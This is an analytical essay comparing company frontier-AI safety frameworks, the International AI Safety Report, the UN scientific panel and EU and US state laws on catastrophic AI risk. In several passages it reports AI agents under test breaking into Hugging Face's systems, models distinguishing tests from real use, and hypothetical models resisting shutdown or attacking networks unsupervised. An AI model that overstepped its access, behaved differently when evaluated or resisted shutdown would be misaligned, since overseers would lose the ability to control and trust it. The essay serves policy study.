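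At Bletchley, a group of about the same size had agreed only on the phrase "issues of control". The ministers' statement shows that a large group of states can agree on fairly exact language, at least when it carries no obligations. The statement used some specialist terms, such as "autonomous replication and adaptation", which Magic, an American developer of coding models, also lists as a threat in its framework. The shared phrase suggests that the ministers and Magic had the same advisers or read the same sources.

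Cyberattacks, which most company frameworks cover, are not among the severe risks that the ministers named.

The British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had promised less. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, so a state could meet the commitment just by taking part in discussions.

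### The Frontier Model Forum's list

The Seoul commitments did not list dangers, so companies had to choose their own. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' consortium, gave a joint account of how they make that choice. By then Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders, and all six members had published a framework.

The Forum considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features:

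- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model adds danger that existing tools, such as search engines, do not.
- **Severity and scale.** Many people could suffer severe harm, or the economic damage could reach tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** There is a believable path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to undo once it starts.

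OpenAI had published a similar set of tests two months earlier, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It referred to Meta's framework when it explained these tests (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*).

| OpenAI, April 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Net new | Heightened marginal risk |
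| Severe | Severity and scale |
| Plausible | Credibility |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Velocity and irreversibility |
| Measurable | No equivalent |

There is good evidence that a way of selecting risks spread between companies. OpenAI's acknowledgement documents its spread from Meta to OpenAI. The dates, the close resemblance and both companies' membership in the Forum are strong evidence, though not quite proof, that it also spread from OpenAI to the Forum.

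The Forum sees an emerging consensus around three kinds of danger. The first is CBRN threats, where a model might give a small group knowledge that only a well-resourced state once had. The second is advanced cyber threats, such as attacks on critical infrastructure that get past current defences or need far less expertise than before. The third is "advanced autonomous behavior", which covers two different worries. An AI system might pursue aims that conflict with what people intend, or AI systems might improve themselves so quickly that nobody can keep up with the risks.

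Most autonomy thresholds concern rapid improvement in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all track whether a model can automate AI research. Crossing such a threshold depends on a model's research ability rather than its obedience, so a perfectly obedient model that did the work of a whole research department would cross it. A minister who takes "autonomy" on a company's list to mean machines escaping human control may therefore have in mind something the threshold doesn't measure.

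Companies also mean different things by "severe". For OpenAI, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would be severe by the Forum's description but not by OpenAI's.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The difficulty with marginal risk is that a developer has to decide what to compare its model with. It can compare every new model with the tools of a particular year (a fixed standard) or with whatever is available at the time, including its competitors' models (a marginal standard).

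The difference grows with each release. Suppose untrained people using 2023 tools have a 5 percent chance of making a certain weapon, and a company must not release a model that raises this chance by 10 percentage points or more. Four developers then release models one after another.

| Release | Chance of success | Increase over the previous release | Increase over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 8 points | 8 points |
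| Second | 21% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Third | 29% | 8 points | 24 points |
| Fourth | 37% | 8 points | 32 points |

These invented numbers illustrate what the Forum calls "risk creep". Every model passes when it is compared with the previous release, even though the danger ends up more than seven times what it was. The second model would already fail if it were compared with the 2023 level instead.

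The practical argument against a fixed standard is that a careful developer loses customers and adds little safety by holding back a dangerous model if anyone can download a similar one from a careless developer. The Forum also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. In June 2025, it left open whether to use a fixed standard. Its members had the following rules at the time.

| Company | What it compares a model with | What a competitor's conduct can change |
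|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The tools of 2023, for the first assessment | It may reconsider required safeguards, but keeps stricter ones than the competitor |
| OpenAI | For biological and chemical weapons, the tools of 2021 | It may adjust safeguards if overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and must announce this |
| Google | Other widely available models, when it sets security levels | Its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on others adopting similar ones |
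| Microsoft | Currently available tools, including downloadable models | Built into the comparison |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Built into the comparison |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | Built into the comparison |

The OpenAI entry combines the Forum's account with the threshold METR quotes. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a fixed standard to decide whether a model is dangerous and a more flexible one to decide what to do about it. Whichever rule a company follows, at least part of its protection depends on how the rest of the industry behaves.

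### Twelve frameworks compared

METR's December 2025 comparison covers the twelve published frameworks and counts how many contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
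| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

The elements that every company accepts are the easiest to promise. Fewer companies commit to a threshold or a halt, which could force them to give up a product. The count also records only whether an element is present, so METR gives G42 the same credit for thresholds as OpenAI, although G42's initial thresholds are two short descriptions.

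The frameworks also overlap in the dangers they cover, though less than a phrase like "the three domains" suggests. By a count of the threats METR lists, eleven frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and six explicitly cover all of CBRN. Ten cover cyberattacks in general, and eight include automated AI research or some form of loss of control. Meta's and G42's frameworks cover neither of those last two. Meta belongs to the Forum, and its framework is consistent with the Forum's statement that each member includes at least two of the three domains.

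Four companies stand out:

- **NVIDIA**, which makes most of its money from chips, lists cyberattacks and CBRN beside manipulation and "unlawful discrimination at-scale". Its risk categories depend on a model's abilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. METR finds no capability thresholds in its framework.
- **Cohere**, which sells models to businesses, is the furthest from the rest. It lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It declined to include nuclear and radiological threats or self-replication because it considers the research on them immature.
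- **xAI** divides risk into malicious use and loss of control, and relies heavily on numerical scores in standard tests, where most companies describe their thresholds in words.
- **Magic** also relies on test scores. Its threats are mostly ones that a coding model could pose, namely cyberattacks, automated AI research and self-replication, with biological weapons as a possible fourth.

Gomez had praised attention to bias and data security in Seoul, and Cohere's framework follows the same priorities. Cohere and Anthropic viewed the danger differently, but both could sign the commitments because signing did not require them to settle that difference.

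Shared advisers probably explain some of the resemblance among the others. METR has written example frameworks and offers to help developers that want to write their own. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades frameworks, contributed to the writing of G42's.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Companies often revise their frameworks, and in 2025 two leading developers diverged on persuasion. OpenAI had rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion under its first framework, but the April 2025 version tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from later that year, includes thresholds for "harmful manipulation". An unusually persuasive model could therefore trigger a review at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

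Some revisions weakened companies' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares successive versions line by line. Google DeepMind had earlier defined one threshold as speeding up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers instead to "historical rates" and drops the example of doubling. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

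Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its safety framework. The company had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but later wrote that it "may notify" them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI also dropped specific capability thresholds from its draft. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those thresholds in tests of cyber ability.

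A company may make such edits because it has become less careful or because it found its first wording impractical. xAI and Google DeepMind did not publish reasons that would let outsiders tell which was the case.

Anthropic did explain a larger change. Version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge to pause if safeguards fall behind. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In place of the automatic pause, the policy has a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provisions for outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

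There is some merit in the company's argument that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the danger still arises and the careful developer has less influence over it. Anthropic's critics reply that the pledge was valuable because it was unconditional. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its promise, and that some now doubt whether any developer's safety commitments are worth having.

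The February policy kept the established vocabulary but withdrew Anthropic's commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the original policy as tying each level of capability to required safeguards, with a pause if the company could not meet them. That pause was the strongest consequence in any of the early if-then rules and a likely model for the halt in the Seoul text. METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development predates the withdrawal by two months.

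### Does everyone acknowledge these risks?

In its June 2025 report, the Forum claims that the risks covered in safety frameworks are "generally acknowledged across jurisdictions", whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. If this were right, it would be a strong reason for companies and governments to share a short list of risks.

The claim is well supported for biological and chemical weapons. The ministers in Seoul cited treaties that had banned both long before chatbots became a concern. The claim is weaker for autonomy. The British government's discussion paper had called catastrophic loss of control "hotly disputed", Cohere rejects self-replication as a category, and the Forum concedes that developers have no established way to assess such threats.

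A more basic problem with the contrast is that broad acknowledgement does not distinguish the Forum's risks from others, because governments acknowledge many other risks too. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union described bias, privacy and fairness as critically important, which is stronger language than some of them would accept for machine autonomy.

The four criteria separate them by excluding slow and diffuse harms from the start. For example, hiring software that rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group slightly more often than others could, over ten years and across thousands of employers, ruin more careers than any cyberattack. However many people it hurt, it would probably fail the velocity criterion, because the damage builds up gradually through small instances, and it might fail the marginal risk criterion, because employers discriminated before they had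 the software. A developer who applied the criteria honestly would leave it out, and the remaining risks would all be sudden and catastrophic.

Coggins and colleagues make the same objection to OpenAI's version. They compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories, and found that OpenAI prioritized parts of only three for evaluation. They argue that a capability does not have to be measurable, new or instantaneous to enable severe harm. The count of three calls for some caution, because the categories differ greatly in size and seriousness, and a policy about catastrophes would not cover most of them anyway.

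The Forum's best defence is that frameworks are only one layer of a company's risk management. An if-then rule takes effect when its condition is met, and a harm that accumulates over ten years may have no clear point at which that happens. Routine testing, complaints procedures and discrimination law may be better suited to dealing with bias. OpenAI did test its o3 and o4-mini models for bias and fairness outside its framework.

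That defence works for the design of a framework, but it doesn't support the claim about universal acknowledgement. It also depends on the other layers having comparable force, and a test for bias has less force if no result can stop a release. NVIDIA covers large-scale discrimination in the same document as CBRN, which shows that leaving it out is a choice.

### What the frameworks bind companies to do

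Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored zero on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100 percent for a full commitment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18.

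A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. Companies that score lower therefore fall short partly by choice, because at least one competitor has already made each of the commitments needed to reach that score.

The companies did best on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, often including who makes the decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for this. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", so a reader often cannot tell what would lead them to hold a model back. For measures against loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, and the median score was 6 percent.

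The scores have limits, most of which the graders acknowledge. The graders read only the frameworks, so a company with good safety practices but a thin framework would score poorly. A company's practices can also be worse than its documents suggest. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing such results. SaferAI had also helped with the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings depend on the method as well. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

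The graders agree more about what the frameworks lack than about which company does best. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) that OpenAI had not shown how it defined its thresholds and that Google DeepMind had given few details of the analysis behind its own. Both companies had agreed in Seoul to explain their thresholds. By July 2026 the leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), these frameworks still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

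Coggins and colleagues instead used what they call affordance analysis, a method from the study of objects that examines what a thing makes easy, hard or impossible for a particular person. In its terms, a locked door "refuses" entry, while a "staff only" sign "requests" that visitors stay out. They classified the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework using verbs that range from "allow" through "encourage" and "request" to "demand". They concluded that the framework "requests" evaluations of a few risks but does not "demand" any.

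This result follows partly from the method. One of their reasons is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary policy could require anything. A law could, and the European Union, California and New York now attach legal duties to frameworks. They also argue that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities because it deleted the labels "low" and "medium" from the new version, though "allows" would be a fairer word.

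Their findings about authority are harder to dismiss because they depend on what OpenAI wrote. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designee appoints its members and can reject its advice. OpenAI added that its leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

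Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for having this advisory group, one of the highest marks in their study, and 50 percent for its ability to challenge management. Both marks are defensible, because OpenAI has described in unusual detail who will examine a dangerous model but lets the chief executive release the model against their advice unless the board steps in.

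## The International AI Safety Report

Company frameworks cover the few dangers each company chose, but governments asked a group of scientists for a fuller account. At the Bletchley summit, the European Union, the United Nations and the countries present agreed to support an international report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

Seventy-five experts produced the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in six months. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. All three summarise existing research and recommend no policies. Bengio wrote in a post about the interim edition, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that leaving out recommendations was part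 of the request for the report.

### Who writes it and who decides

The 2026 edition had more than thirty writers. None of them listed a post at a frontier developer, whereas a third of the authors of *Frontier AI Regulation* did. The text goes through three stages:

1. Outside specialists comment on early drafts.
2. A combined draft goes to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies, to a group of senior advisers, and to companies and civil society organisations.
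3. The writers and Bengio consider the comments and make changes "where appropriate".

Nobody outside the writing team can veto a sentence. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report. The British government runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, but Bengio says the government agreed that the scientists should have "complete independence".

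Each edition of the report carries a disclaimer explaining that a country doesn't accept the text by nominating a panel member. Citing the report as something that thirty governments agree on would therefore be a mistake. The scientists could be much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration because no government had to approve what they wrote.

In January 2025, the panel had nominees from 30 countries, including China and the United States. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed the other 29 countries but not the United States. Their list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete.

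Companies have gained a larger role since the interim edition, from which Bengio excluded private-sector input "to avoid conflicts of interest". Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, when OpenAI joined the list and Zhipu.ai was no longer on it. About thirty civil society organisations also commented. Determining whose comments changed the wording would require access to the drafts.

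### Three kinds of risk

All three editions sort risks by how the harm comes about:

- **Malicious use.** This is misuse under another name, as when a scammer uses AI to write convincing messages.
- **Malfunctions.** A system causes harm that nobody intended, for example by inventing facts when a user asks for advice.
- **Systemic risks.** The harm comes from widespread use across the economy and society, even if every system works properly. For example, companies might automate so much office work that many people lose their jobs. (EU law uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, as Bengio and colleagues point out.)

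The 2026 edition covers eight risks. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control roughly match the Frontier Model Forum's three domains. The other five are criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, unreliable systems, disruption of the labour market, and threats to human autonomy. Company frameworks don't cover most of these five, although Google DeepMind has thresholds for manipulation.

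Bengio and colleagues use "human autonomy" to mean people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. They cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of people who use AI companions become lonelier. Company frameworks usually use "autonomy" to mean what an AI system can do without people. A company and a ministry could therefore both say they monitor autonomy risks when the company is testing a model's research skills and the ministry is surveying users about loneliness.

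The report also has a different purpose from a framework. A company applying a capability threshold has to decide whether its model has crossed it, even if the test results are ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues can call the evidence mixed and leave the question open, and the report doesn't require anyone to act.

### From thirteen risks to eight

| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
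|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 75 | 96 | More than 100 |
| Focus | Risks of general-purpose AI | Risks of general-purpose AI | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI |
| Malicious use | Fake content, disinformation, cyber offence, dual-use science | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
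| Malfunctions | Product failures, bias, loss of control | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, global AI divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | The same six | Jobs, human autonomy |

The interim edition covered only systems at least as capable as the most advanced at the time, a scope close to the Bletchley definition of frontier AI.

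In 2024 Bengio said the report took "a broad view on AI safety" that included bias and the environment. Two years later Bengio and colleagues dropped both, along with privacy, copyright, market concentration and the global divide. They wanted to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and are the least understood scientifically. They also wanted to complement a new UN panel with a wider remit. They justified this focus by citing the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments had also treated frontier risks separately from fairness and privacy.

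It is reasonable for two scientific bodies to divide the work, but the new list is easy to misread as a ranking of risks by importance. It omits bias, which the interim edition had called "a well-evidenced problem" and which nobody had solved by 2026. Bias may have been left out partly because scientists already understood it fairly well, although AI-generated scams are also well documented and stayed in. The list now looks more like a company framework, since three of its eight risks match the Forum's domains, compared with three of thirteen before, but the stated reason for the change has nothing to do with companies.

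### How the evidence changed

The International AI Safety Report describes in words, rather than on a numerical scale, how well research supports each claim. Comparing the first and latest editions shows which risks have become better documented.

| Risk | May 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake content | Relatively well documented | Well documented, but few systematic data on how common or severe the harm is |
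| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Criminals and state-associated groups actively use AI; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software |
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current systems lack the necessary abilities | Current systems still lack them, but are improving in relevant areas |
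| Jobs | Many economists expect new jobs to offset losses, possibly completely | No effect on total employment, but signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations |

The case that AI helps with cyberattacks changed most, from speculation about what it might do to reports of attackers using it. The evidence on biological weapons changed less than it appears. Developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out a danger, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that a model has helped anyone make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues also note that it is hard to tell whether the need for materials still holds back people trying to make one.

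The International AI Safety Report's conclusion about loss of control stayed the same, but confidence in the tests for dangerous abilities fell. By 2026, models more commonly distinguished tests from real use, so a test could miss one of these abilities.

An annual report also dates quickly. The first full edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, including a score on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

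The team later began publishing shorter "key updates" between editions. The first, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, subtitled "First Key Update", came out in October 2025. It covers models that reason step by step and work independently for longer, and what these abilities mean for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight.

### Technical fixes, company evidence and consensus

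*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the January 2025 edition and criticises its focus on technical ways to reduce risk. It argues that reliability is not the same as safety, because technical measures seldom address the setting in which people use a system. For instance, if a hospital installed a program that assessed patients accurately in tests, then dismissed the nurses who would have caught its rare mistakes, patients would be less safe even though the program was as reliable as before.

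The critique and the report agree that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from real ones. They differ more over remedies, but the report has since changed. Its third chapter, called "Technical approaches to risk management" in 2025, was titled "Risk management" in 2026 and discusses institutional problems and ways to make society more resilient. The new chapter answers part of the critique, though it may not have been written in response to it.

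The report's dependence on company evidence is harder to fix. Much of what is new in 2026 about biological weapons comes from developers' tests of their own models, and some of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' security analyses. Scientists can't easily replace this evidence because, as Bengio noted in the interim edition, companies often deny independent auditors the access they need. He justified inviting companies to contribute by saying that they drive the advances in AI and also research its risks. Leaving the final decision to independent writers protects the report's wording, but it doesn't help if a company never publishes an unwelcome result.

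A consensus report might also hide minority views. Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft of the interim edition could have their objections printed in it. The only one who appears there is Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who thought the tone "excessively negative" and considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The two later editions list no section for such objections in their contents, perhaps because nobody asked for one.

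Bengio and his colleagues have answered this concern mainly by describing disagreements in the text. They write in the first two editions that they still disagree on "several questions, minor and major", including how plausible loss of control is. The senior advisers in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about such warnings. The report's scope probably limits debate more than the search for consensus does, since only risks within that scope get a section, even if they are disputed.

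### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task, but its authority comes from the UN General Assembly, which created it without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel has forty members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

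The panel's mandate is to assess research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI outside the military domain, in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution names no specific danger. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or frontier models, and says far more about human rights, open-source software and the gap between rich and poor countries. In Entman's terms, the Assembly left the panel to define the problem.

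The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) covered seven domains, including the environment, democracy, culture and child safety. Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel's report linked AI systems that reinforce users' beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

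The first thematic brief was much narrower, dealing with an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

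Whether the incident was loss of control depends on the definition. In February, Bengio and colleagues had limited the term to AI systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". People stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't meet that definition. The UN brief uses the term to mean that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The incident arguably fits that description, although the panel says only that the conditions for loss of control were present. Bengio chaired one group and co-chaired the other, and they published their definitions within seven months of each other.

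The brief also exposes a weakness in the International AI Safety Report's category of malfunctions, which includes both unreliable output and loss of control. Ordinary errors become less likely as a system becomes more competent. But the panel explains, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, that greater competence can make matters worse when a system is misaligned, because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. A developer who treated unreliable output and loss of control as the same problem could therefore fix the first and worsen the second.

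### Borrowed terms

Some terms from company frameworks have reached a government text through the report. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised its attention to "dangerous capability thresholds and 'if-then' safety commitments". He was describing the report rather than Indian policy, but the foreword shows how a minister can pick up such terms from scientists without any contact with a company.

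Another phrase from the report has reached the UN. Bengio and colleagues use "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early, with measures that may not work, and waiting for proof while people remain exposed to harm. The UN panel's preliminary report uses the same phrase for a similar problem, according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. Bengio is the most likely link. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, could also be the link, since he sat on the report's advisory panel in 2024 and 2025 and now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Because the two bodies have people in common, readers shouldn't count their agreement about a risk as two independent findings.

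## Legal definitions in the European Union, California and New York

A company can promise in its framework to prevent "severe" harm without saying how much harm that is. Legislators who attach a penalty to such a promise have to be more exact, because developers need to know when their duties begin. California, New York and Illinois now define catastrophic risk by the same numbers: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. European Union law covers many of the same dangers but sets no numerical thresholds.

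### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities" that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws.

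The European Commission appointed independent experts to work out the details in a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess:

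- **CBRN:** help that leads to attacks or accidents
- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- **Cyber offence:** help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- **Harmful manipulation:** the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They have to consider examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power, most of which company frameworks leave out. They should consider how fast a harm arrives and whether anyone can reverse it, much as under the Frontier Model Forum's criteria, but a slow harm can still qualify as a systemic risk.

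The four named risks get stricter treatment than the rest. For each, a company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company chooses these levels itself, justifies them and adds a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, receives the full framework and a report on each model.

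### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the statute, which the policy archive reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk has to pass two tests to count as catastrophic:

- **Size.** A single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. A fall in a company's share price does not count.
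- **Route.** The model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways. It gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; it commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must both meet a harm threshold and arise through one of the three routes. The summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* instead lists the thresholds and routes as alternatives. Under that reading, any model that evaded its developer's control would be a catastrophic risk, however little harm it could do.

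The statute also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, which makes marginal risk part of the law. The other source cannot be a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's provides the same information. This restriction avoids the "risk creep" that the Forum described, at least for information.

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, have the same substance and nearly the same wording as those in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

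| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation; others that the company identifies | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and certain crimes, evasion of control | Same as California | Same as California |
| People killed or seriously injured | No number | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
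| Damage | No sum | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Developers covered | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California |
| What they publish | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to manage systemic risk | A framework and a report on each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of an annual independent audit |
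| What they report to the authorities | The framework, model reports, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries; a disclosure statement naming major owners | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries; the redacted audit report |

New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, the duties to publish a framework and pay for an audit begin a year later.

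None of the three state laws sets its own limit on a model's capabilities. Developers choose their own thresholds but must describe them. Once a developer has published a framework, breaking it violates the statute. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $3 million for a violation after the first. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

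A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A large developer can therefore no longer make a material change without giving reasons, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025. The rule would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pause pledge in February 2026.

### Two invented incidents

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and all three state laws are fully in force. The developer's model is big enough for all four texts to apply, and it is involved in two incidents.

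In the first, a company lets an AI agent maintain its network without supervision. The agent breaks into the systems of several shipping firms and destroys their records. This causes $600 million of damage, but nobody is hurt.

In the second, a group of hospitals uses the model to calculate drug doses. One night it gets a calculation wrong, and 60 patients die before the staff notice and switch it off.

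The developer would probably have to report both incidents to the European authorities and neither to the states.

| Incident | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised cyberattack, $600 million | 5 days | No report | No report |
| Dosing error, 60 deaths | 10 days | No report | No report |
| The same cyberattack, but $1.2 billion | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
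| The same dosing system, but it resists attempts to switch it off | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A cyberattack that a criminal directs at every step, $2 billion | 5 days | No report | No report |

The $600 million attack involves one of the three kinds of conduct California's definition covers, but it does too little damage to qualify. The hospital error does enough harm but involves none of the three, because the model did not help with a weapon or evade control, and an unintentional mistake is not murder or assault. California and New York also require a report when "loss of control" of a model injures even one person. That requirement does not appear to cover the hospital error, since staff could switch the model off. However, the statutes do not define "loss of control", and a court might interpret these terms more broadly.

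The last row shows a larger gap. The states count a cyberattack only if the AI system acts without meaningful human oversight, whereas most company frameworks also address criminals who use a model as a tool. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered attacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, including those in which a model gave a person precise instructions. The hypothetical $600 million attack would have met that bill's definition if it had hit a power grid.

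Under the Code, a developer has to report a single death if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. In the three states, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury.

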